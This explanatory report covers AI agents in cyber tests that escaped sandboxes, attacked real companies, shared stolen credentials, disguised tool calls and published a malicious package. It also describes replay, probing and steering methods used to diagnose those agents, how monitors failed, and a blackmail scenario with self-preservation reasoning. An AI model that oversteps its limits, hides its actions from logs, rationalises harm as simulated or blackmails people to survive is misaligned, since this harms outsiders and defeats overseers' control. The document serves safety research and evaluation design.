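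The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI describes the search for ready-made solutions as a primary motive, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden text for any task, but they inferred from published material that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

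The ExploitGym test was meant to measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack without help. Once agents shared discoveries, a result could no longer be attributed to a single agent. The records also became less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings can both be true if there is more than one copy of the record. Anyone who wants to explain an agent's behaviour from transcripts should still log the tool calls somewhere the agent can't write.

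### Tests can be more dangerous than the product

In all three cases, the testers had switched off safeguards that are in place in the versions customers use. They had good reason to, because if a filter blocks every attempted cyberattack, the test measures the filter and not what the model could do for someone who got past it. But the filter also protects outsiders, so when it is off, the sandbox has to protect them alone.

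The safeguards missing from these tests offer considerable protection. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. It found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked its first three incidents.

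Causal experiments on a model's internals can create the same danger without anyone switching off a filter. If researchers suspect that an internal component keeps the office agent from deleting files, the direct test is to ablate that component. If they are right, the ablation removes that restraint. They should therefore choose a sandbox that can contain the more dangerous agent the intervention may produce.

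### An instruction is not a boundary

A rollout's probability has one factor for the agent, π, and one for the world, W. A prompt changes π, while a sandbox changes W. If the machine has no route to the internet, the agent can't reach a real company, however hard it tries. If the route is open and the prompt forbids the attempt, safety depends on what the agent chooses to do in every run.

An agent can make that choice wrongly even when it has the relevant information. According to Wijk and colleagues, the OpenAI agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, and joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some refused, and a few tried to obstruct the others, but the refusals left the attack route open.

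AISI had given no specific instruction against using the internet in this way or manipulating people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction remains correct even if someone has misconfigured the machine. A false claim is worse than saying nothing, because it gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the simulation.

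The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured shows that a prompt and its surrounding software can help a lot, but they aren't enough. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 of them joined the attack. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. That could still be too many, because a single agent found the working credentials and posted them for all the others.

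### Tasks that nobody can solve

Many of the agents that went furthest were stuck on their tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 tasks are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents took part in the message board more often when it allowed them to reason for longer.

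Anthropic's incidents follow a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its fictional target before it turned to the real company, and the research model could not reach its target at all. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up, but the set-up did not let it.

These are observations, not results from randomly assigning agents to possible and impossible tasks. An impossible task probably makes agents more likely to break the rules, but AISI's evidence shows that it isn't necessary. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

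Confirming that a task can be solved takes little effort compared with the harm an unsolvable one can cause. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, and AISI is adding similar checks. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely. Some researchers will still want to use impossible tasks to learn what an agent does when it is stuck. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. Such tasks need tighter containment than ordinary ones because they are designed to tempt the agent to leave the sandbox.

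### What realism is worth

AISI gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would have it too. A test without that access may underestimate what someone could do with the model, and a developer who relies on the result may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was unpersuaded. He was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. Given that it had also disabled the filters, he did not find the outcome surprising.

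Open access is also less realistic than it seems. The websites and people respond as they really would, so the world factor is real, but AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on real people, or to what extent they thought the situation was fictional. If an agent treats the live internet as part of an exercise, the test exposes outsiders to the full risk without showing what the agent would do if it knew the consequences were real.

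Narrower access is a sensible compromise, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service that gave them only narrow access. They had to find unknown flaws to do so, and they set off alarms and crashed a server before they reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's models, by contrast, used an open connection, and nobody noticed for months. Even a barrier that a strong agent can eventually break gives people time and warning, provided someone acts on the warning.

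For most causal questions about an agent, there is even less reason to allow live access. Researchers who want to know which input led to a deletion need realistic inputs, but they can copy the necessary files, web pages and tools into a sealed machine beforehand. Like a mock, the copy can't handle requests that nobody foresaw, but its failures affect nothing outside the experiment.

### What the evaluators changed

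AISI now requires researchers to justify internet access for each test. Anthropic requires its testers to use, by default, a sealed sandbox that connects only to the model, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Someone must verify this setup before every test. The tested model also tries to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI has moved high-risk work from containers to virtual machines and added separate network barriers around the sandbox and around the group of computers that hosts it, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to let a model out.

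All three are also adding live monitoring of tests. Anthropic's new monitor is meant to block a suspicious tool call before it executes, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this was a test on a known case that the company had already used to improve its monitoring. Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. Anthropic tested one that reviews transcripts afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, the monitor also misclassified the incident as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour.

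Staff also need a rule for how to respond to an alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received a correct warning, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

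## Replaying a recorded run with one thing changed

After an agent has done harm, its developers usually still have the transcript, a record of everything the model read and wrote. Researchers can use it to investigate what caused an attack on a real company, for example, without repeating the attack. In a replay, they put the model back at any point in the transcript, change one thing it had read and see what it does next. A replay has no side effects as long as nobody executes the actions the model proposes, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times.

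### From transcript to comparison

Suppose the office agent deleted a batch of project folders just after reading a directory listing that included a backup folder. Researchers suspect that the line about the backup led to the deletion. They cut the transcript right after the listing, where the model's context ended before the decision, and remove the backup line from a second copy. The same model then continues from each copy 200 times, with the original sampling settings. A grader, usually another language model with written criteria, marks whether each continuation ends in deletion. If 160 of the unedited replays and 90 of the edited ones do, the backup line raised the probability of deletion from 45% to 80% at that point in that run.

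*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this comparison to find out whether an agent failed because of how its software managed its context. Let c be the recorded context and c̃ the edited one. Researchers draw N actions a from the model given c, and N actions ã from the model given c̃. If D is the set of actions that count as deletion, the estimated effect of the edit is

Δ = (1/N) × ∑ 1[ã ∈ D] − (1/N) × ∑ 1[a ∈ D]

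where 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 200 replays on each side, the standard error of the 35-point difference above is about 4.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Rerunning the whole task would cost more and would be harder to interpret, since later steps may diverge for reasons that have nothing to do with the edit.

Edited replays are compared with unedited replays rather than with the original run because language models choose their words partly at random, and the original run is only one sample. If the agent deletes the folders in only one run out of twenty, almost any edited replay will seem to have fixed the problem. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agent failures, uses a control it calls a placebo, which puts the agent's original action back at the same step, through the same restart procedure, and samples a new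 continuation. This also reveals any change in behaviour caused by the restart itself.

### Who answers the tool calls?

A one-step replay ends with the model's next action, so it can only test claims about that action. An agent that opens one more file before deleting everything would appear harmless. A longer replay would reveal the deletion, but it needs a result for each tool call, and the recorded results only fit the recorded actions. If the original agent deleted a folder and the replayed agent asks for a list of its contents, the transcript contains no result for that call.

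If the original run was in a sandbox, researchers may also be able to restore the environment. *ReplayRCA* re-executes the recorded actions from the beginning in an environment without randomness, and checks that every response matches the original byte for byte before it replaces an action. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores the same snapshot twice, so both branches start from the same state and differ only in the action.

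Running two full continuations for every action would take too much compute, so that method replays only some actions, each with a known probability, and uses the results to correct a prediction that takes little compute. For example, the predicted effect may be 0.3 when the true effect is 0.5. If the chance of a replay is one in four, a replayed action gets an estimate of 0.3 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.1, which is far too high. In the other three cases out of four, the estimate stays at 0.3, so the average is exactly 0.5.

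Nobody has a snapshot of the public internet, so when Anthropic replayed several steps of runs that had reached it, another Claude model invented the tool outputs. Those replays show what the agent would attempt, but not whether a real server would have given it access.

### Mythos 5: more doubt, the same actions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applied these methods to the three break-ins the company had reported in July. For the run where Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, the researchers chose two decision points, action 58, when the model was only exploring which services it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the package plan. They edited the preceding tool outputs to look more real or more simulated, for instance by adding details of genuine or fake security certificates, and then sampled five turns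 from each point.

At action 67, the signs of reality made the model more likely to write that its target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but the share of replays in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. At action 58, it acted outside its sandbox in between 74% and 89% of replays, whether the evidence pointed to reality, to simulation or to neither. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

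A model could accept that its targets "might be real" and carry on because it still considered a simulation more likely, for example if its confidence that they were real had risen only from 5% to 30%. Carrying on therefore doesn't show that the model was indifferent to whether its targets were real. In a stronger edit, the researchers added a line to a tool output that called the server a "live host on the public internet" and ruled out an imitation. Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. So the model did respond to the fact that a target was real, but only when a message stated it outright. The results fit a model that kept going for as long as it could still describe the target as simulated.

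Another edit left the evidence unchanged and added a user message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two cases.

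The 90% figure is easier to interpret than the decline. If the turns in between came from the original recording, the model wrote them without having seen a reminder, so the edited transcript shows an agent that ignored the reminder for three turns. The model may continue the same way partly because of that odd history. In a live run, most agents would have stopped at once, so such a history would seldom arise.

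### Opus 4.7: real, but permitted?

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model had described the company as real in its written reasoning, so the researchers tested a second possible cause, that the model assumed it had permission. They edited the run in three ways and counted how often the model then acted against the real company.

| Edit | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
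|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would give each difference from the unedited replays a standard error of about nine points. The registration record's two-point effect would then be indistinguishable from zero, while the notice's 46-point effect would be about five times its standard error. The notice also changed the kind of action taken. Nearly all the remaining actions were reading, some of it on public pages.

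The replays separated two explanations that the original run could not. Proof that the company existed did not change the attack rate, while a sign that the model lacked permission cut it by two thirds. The practical fix is therefore to state which systems are off limits and to train models to ask who owns a target and who authorised the attack. Opus 4.7's reasoning raised either question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

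### The research model's lucky stop

In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application, recognised the company as real and stopped. Anthropic had presented this in July as grounds for cautious optimism, since the most recent of the three models had behaved best. But in replays from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten further actions only 5.5% of the time.

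A model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop later. If every further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Evidence that the situation was real still affected this model's behavior. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, a technique called prefilling. The model backed off every time when the opening asserted that the situation was real, and never when it asserted a simulation. With a neutral opening, the model backed off 14% of the time, compared with 5.5% without any prefill. Inserting text may therefore have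 had an effect of its own, so 14% is the fair baseline for the other two openings.

Earlier in the run, the model had tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays, so the mistake was typical of the model in that position. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always looked for simulated ones.

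Replays can also test a fix. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without a penalty by giving a valid reason. The model did so within four turns in every replay that started when it found that its assigned target was down. In replays that started later, after it had deliberated about the internet, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. In a smaller set of replays, the researchers continued the runs after a safety filter had blocked an action. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped targeting the real company.

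### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models mistaking the real systems for part of the simulation. This explanation is testable because, if the false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should prevent them.

The replays partly support this for the research model, whose decision to stop depended on evidence that the situation was real. They don't support it for Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it described as real. Mythos 5 is the hardest case, because evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, until the model could no longer explain the evidence away.

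A related experiment showed that Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. The researchers gave each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. For the research model's period of deliberation, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the fresh copies answered a direct question, while the models in the original runs commented only when they chose to. Even so, the gap for Mythos 5 is too large to be explained only by the evidence being hard to interpret.

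The researchers also cut the transcripts at many points and inserted a question, as if a person had interrupted the run. Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers soon after it committed to the package plan, but in only about 15% by action 250. It acknowledged harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

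In 75% of samples, Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the permission did not cover such a system. Answers that change so much with the wording of the question are poor evidence of any fixed belief.

In its revised explanation, Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness, but does not say that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its readings of the model's activations only weakly suggest hidden doubt. Anthropic is right to be cautious, because a replay can show whether an action depends on a piece of evidence, but doesn't settle whether to call the state behind that pattern a belief. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about that.

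The company's ranking of its methods is more surprising. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about replays. Yet the July mistake came from taking written reasoning at face value, and the replays helped expose it.

Separate experiments at AISI support the same conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the institute's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

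### Edits the model would not have written

A replay tests the effect of the whole edited text, including anything odd about it. Research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, has made it clearer how much this matters. Researchers can cut that chain at any sentence and let the model continue.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 chains of thought that one model had written on ten mathematics problems. For each sentence they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They then kept the replacements that differed in meaning. If A is the final answer with sentence S in place, and A′ the final answer when a different sentence T takes its place, then

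importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was first on course to answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older method, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, missed this turning point. Across the 20 reasoning chains, sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered more than sentences that calculated.

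An agent may settle on its plan well before it issues the harmful command, in which case an edit just before the command could have no effect. That might explain why signs that the situation was real failed to deter Mythos 5 at action 67, but not why they also failed at action 58, before it had committed to the plan.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether artificial edits give reliable answers. In their main scenario, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in another context. The researchers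 then had the model generate many candidate sentences at the same position and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether.

The likely reason is that a sentence the model didn't generate doesn't fit the surrounding thought, so the model ignores or corrects it. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the model's immediate plan in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated. Artificial edits can work, as the research model's prefills show, but a null result from one is weak evidence that the idea in it has no influence.

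Letting the model write its own edits is not always practical. Opus 4.7 questioned its permission in 1.5% of replays, so collecting 100 natural examples would take almost 7,000 samples. This method also works only for text that the model writes. An edited tool output has to match what the real tool would have returned, and output that labels the server "not a range replica" does not.

Removing a thought raises a different difficulty, because the model may think it again. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain, and counted how many attempts this took. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the distribution of outcomes, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more influence. These results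 undermine the obvious explanation that the models resorted to blackmail because of their stated wish to survive. The researchers add that a motive could still operate inside a model without appearing in its text.

Models may also notice edits to their own words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models trained to act as assistants recognise and react to their own generations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by asking them, after a conversation, whether all of their earlier words were theirs. Researchers could add this question to the end of their replays. If a model identifies edited transcripts more often than chance, it can detect the edit. The model might not have noticed before it was asked, but the result would be a reason to try a less conspicuous edit.

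### What the cut leaves in place

A replay that starts at action 67 keeps the 66 actions before it. By then Mythos 5 had left its intended environment and spent many turns describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that misconduct in a replay may partly continue misconduct already in the transcript.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how such an influence can persist after its source is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. From 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took chains of thought that never mentioned it. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual rather than sudden. The hint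 had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, and those choices remained in the copied sentences.

If a false statement in an agent's prompt works in the same way, deleting it at action 67 would not show what the agent would have done without it. The replay measures only the effect the statement still has at that point, after it has already influenced everything earlier in the run. To measure its full effect, researchers have to rerun the agent from the beginning with a corrected prompt, which requires a whole simulated world.

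### When the grader is wrong

Anthropic used language models to grade the thousands of continuations because there were too many for people to read, and it could not check every verdict by hand. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. Suppose that in both conditions a grader recognises a share s of the harmful continuations and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harm is p, the measured rate is sp + f(1 − p). When an edit changes the true rate to p′, the measured difference is (s − f)(p′ − p), so the grader's errors shrink a real difference but can't create one where none exists. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true drop of 46 points would appear as about 37.

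This holds only if the grader errs equally often in both conditions, which is doubtful when the edit changes how the model describes its actions. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A grader with the same weakness would flag fewer actions in replays where the model claims that everything is simulated, so the edit would seem to change the model's behaviour even if it changed only the commentary. Researchers can guard against this by hiding the reasoning from the grader when it judges the tool calls.

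### Another model in the same seat

Researchers can easily replay an existing transcript with a newer model to see whether it would have behaved better. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of one-turn replays, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. The ranking of the models depended on the transcript. At the point where the research model began to attack its neighbours on the network, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75% of replays.

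This is weaker evidence than replaying a model's own run. The newer model has to continue from a history of choices it might never have made. It may refuse because the history looks foreign, or go along because so much has already happened. A single turn also gives it no chance to return to the attack by another route. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 in simulated versions of the exercise from the start, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. The simulator was trying to provoke misconduct, so that figure isn't an estimate of how often Opus 5 would do harm in ordinary use. But its perfect record on the Mythos 5 transcript, taken alone, would have suggested a figure near zero.

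## Which claims about an agent's internals can be checked without letting it act

The restart procedure used in replays also works for changes inside a model. Researchers leave the transcript unchanged, alter the activations while the model processes it, and look at what the model would do next. They could test the disk agent's suspected backup signal this way without deleting any folders. Whether this test is enough depends on what they want to claim about the signal.

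| Claim | For the disk agent | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present in the activations | The activations show whether a backup exists | Recordings of past runs |
| A component changes the next action | Ablating the backup signal makes deletion less likely at this point | Restarting the model with the component altered and reading its action probabilities |
| A component changes behaviour over many steps | The ablated agent completes more runs without deleting a project folder | Whole runs in a simulated file server |
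| A component changes real outcomes | The company loses less data | Evidence from the real file server |

The claims further down the table are more useful to the company and harder to test. A researcher can easily test one claim and then report the next one down, which the test did not cover.

### Reading information off recordings

To show that the agent's activations contain the backup information, researchers record them at the moment of decision in many past runs. They train a probe on some of the runs and test it on the others. The main danger is that the probe detects something that merely accompanies the backup. If servers with backups tend to have long directory listings, a probe that detects only long listings will score well.

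Okcu and colleagues used their maze agent's activations to predict how firmly it had settled on a move, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values. A predictor that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64. Much of the apparent success therefore required no access to the model's internals.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three open models scenarios in which a stated policy forbade an available tool call. For each scenario, they used one prompt to ask the model for a verdict on the call, ALLOW or BLOCK, and another to ask it to choose its next action. They trained a probe on activations from the verdict prompts and applied it unchanged to those from the action prompts. They also removed words that gave the answer away and tested the probe on types of scenario it had not seen.

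The probe had a 0.76 to 0.88 chance of ranking a random unsafe case above a random safe one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These figures come from each model's best layer, which the researchers identified afterwards, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, information about whether an action was forbidden was available while the models were choosing, and the models sometimes preferred an action they had correctly judged forbidden.

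Asking the model cannot replace a recording, because the question can change what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues had models state whether they needed a calculator before solving each arithmetic problem. Compared with the ordinary prompt, this changed whether they used the calculator on 18% to 49% of problems, depending on the model.

### What Mythos 5's activations suggest

In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic used two tools to read the activations from that run and check whether the model's internal state matched its words. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of English that describes what the activation encodes. The template lens scores single words by how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before that word in a large body of text.

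Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions contained a "this is real" signal, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the description referred to a real Stripe page. The template lens gave weak evidence in the same direction. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had elevated scores at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control text.

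Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can confabulate, producing a fluent description with no basis in the activation, and scores for single words are hard to interpret. Page content alone could also explain the results for the 44 actions. The model was on the real internet, so an activation that encoded only what was on the page could yield a description of a real Stripe page, even if the model hadn't concluded that it was dealing with a real company. Anthropic doesn't report how often the autoencoder outputs "real" when a model is working in an actual simulation, which would provide a baseline for this count.

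The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers to later questions as rationalisation. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. The company says a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that the situation was simulated.

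For the internal research model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because the answers in which the model stopped contain no argument for continuing.

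To learn whether anything the tools detected influenced the attack, researchers would have to change it and see whether the next action changes.

### Changing the next action

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on 240 scenarios with a forbidden but possible action. For each scenario they listed the forbidden call and several alternatives, and calculated a score for the model's preference:

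m = ℓ(forbidden call) − log ∑ exp ℓ(alternative)

Here ℓ is the average log probability per token that the model assigns to the text of a call, and the sum runs over the alternatives. A higher m means a stronger preference for the forbidden call. For the disk agent, that call could be "delete the folder" and the alternatives could be "list the largest files" and "ask the user". The model doesn't have to write any of these calls, and nothing executes.

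The researchers used 180 scenarios to find two steering directions and tested them on the other 60. The verdict direction pushed the model's verdict towards BLOCK, and the action direction pushed its choice of action away from the forbidden call. The verdict direction reliably changed the verdict, but at the standard strength its effect on the choice of action was 1.0% to 3.6% as large as the action direction's, depending on the model.

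Next, they put the verdict and the choice in one sequence, so the word BLOCK appeared in the text before the model chose an action. They steered the activations just before the verdict and held the written word fixed. This raised the log-odds of BLOCK by 4.2 to 18.7 but moved the later preference score by less than 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a random push. Steering at the point of action moved the score by 0.04 to 0.21.

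Safety verdicts may still influence actions, because holding the written verdict fixed blocks the most obvious route, in which the model reads its own verdict. Chen and colleagues tested Mistral by replacing the activations at the verdict with those from a matching scenario under the opposite policy, and they let the written verdict change too. The model's action preference shifted strongly when the written verdict changed and hardly at all when it stayed the same. In Mistral, the verdict seems to affect the action mainly through the written text.

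This experiment is also missing from the study of calculators and search engines, in which Cheng and colleagues steered only along the direction that predicted a tool call. Researchers can also steer along the "need" direction and measure the probability of a tool call, much as Chen and colleagues did with verdicts. Cheng and colleagues argued that this would not be meaningful, because no output faithfully shows how a model internally represents its need. The test would still show whether the direction affects the decision, though it would not prove that the direction represents need.

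A preference score covers only the actions on the list, so it would miss an agent that responds to steering by moving the folders somewhere else. A shift in the score also doesn't show how often the agent would choose differently. Researchers can measure that by sampling the model's replies or by studying decisions with only two options.

### Why a changed action needs a control

Steering by Cheng and colleagues reversed most of a model's mistaken decisions about whether to call a tool. They report no trial with a random direction of the same size, so some of the effect could come from any large perturbation. Steering suppressed needless calls with 94.5% to 100% success, but this is weaker evidence because disrupting the model's processing could easily stop it from producing the special token that opens a tool call. The 66.2% to 100% success in inducing missing calls is more convincing, since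 disruption would rarely produce that token where the model had not been about to write it.

Okcu and colleagues' steering had a 3.6% success rate, but a random direction, which they tested as a control, did equally well. Without that control, someone could have mistaken the 3.6% for a small but real effect.

Other interventions by Okcu and colleagues show that the largest effect isn't always the best evidence. Skipping part of one layer changed up to 29.2% of moves, but it had no target move, and they treat it as a measure of disruption. Patching in the activations for a whole stretch of reasoning from another decision changed only 25.0% of moves, but 20.8% of all cases switched to the patch's target, the move that the other decision favoured. The agent had four possible moves, so if the patch had only caused confusion, about a third of the changed moves would have matched the target by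 chance. More than four fifths did.

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that influence whether models propose harmful tool calls. Random directions hardly changed the rate of harmful proposals. But in one large model, a direction they calculated from shuffled labels, which should have carried no information about harm, had a larger effect than the direction they were testing.

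A likely reason is that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is mostly one along which the model's activations vary little. A direction calculated from real activations is one along which they vary a lot, even if the labels are wrong. For the disk agent, a stricter control would be to calculate a "backup" direction from the same recordings after shuffling the labels that mark which runs had a backup.

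A negative steering result should be checked against a steering direction already known to work in the same model. Okcu and colleagues had no such control, so their negative result may mean only that their steering method does not work on that model.

### What the changed component represents

An intervention can pass these controls and still not do what its name suggests. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* describes a test in which a model had to choose the cheapest service available under given rules about time or permissions. For each case, the researchers trained a vector to make the model choose as if a different condition applied, such as another user's permissions. Adding the vector to the activations raised the number of correct choices under the new condition from 35 to 119 of 128.

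They then redistributed the prices and requirements among the same services. If the vector had conveyed the new condition, the model should have worked out the new best choice. Instead, it was correct in 30 of 128 cases, compared with 37 without the vector. In 33 cases, up from 6, it chose the service that had been correct during training. When the researchers asked separately whether a service was eligible, using the original prices and requirements, the edited model's answers matched the unedited model's token for token.

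The model did better when the researchers stated the new condition in the text. It chose correctly in 65 of the 128 redistributed cases and answered 96 of 128 eligibility questions correctly, up from 24. So the vector had mostly pushed the model towards particular names.

The disk researchers can run similar checks, all of which stop before anything executes. If their direction only favours deleting folders with "old" in their names, renaming the folders will reveal it. They can also ask the steered model whether a backup exists, or give it a different task that depends on the same fact, such as deciding whether to make a copy before installing an update. If steering changes what the model chooses to delete but not these other responses, the label "backup signal" is probably wrong.

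### From one action to a whole run

Suppose the ablation passes these tests and lowers the chance of deletion from 80% to 30% at one decision. In a real session, the disk may still be nearly full afterwards, so the agent faces the choice again. If it makes five decisions, each with an independent 30% chance of deletion, it has an 83% chance of deleting something at least once. Without the ablation, the chance is almost 100%, so the ablation lowers it by only about 17 points over the run, compared with 50 points at a single decision.

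The decisions would not be independent, because each depends on how the server responded to the previous one. To learn the true difference, the researchers have to let the ablated agent act on a simulated file server and compare complete runs, and they still can't be sure how closely the simulator matches the real server.

Bonás and colleagues first recorded the tool calls proposed by steered models, without executing any. They then applied the same directions, at the same strengths, to agents whose calls executed in simulated environments. Only some of the steering significantly changed how often the agents carried out harmful actions. Evidence about proposed calls is a reasonable guide to which interventions deserve a full simulation, but it can't replace one.

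### Steering a robot arm

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested whether words that such a model learned before its robot training still influence the robot's movements.

Part of each layer in these models adds up a fixed set of vectors wᵢ, and the input x determines the weight fᵢ(x) of each one:

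output = ∑ᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The researchers translated each vector into the words it makes more likely. They chose groups of vectors related to ideas such as "slow" or "fast" and set the weights of a whole group to a constant α, whatever the camera showed. This method needs no additional training data, which helps in robotics, where data are expensive to collect.

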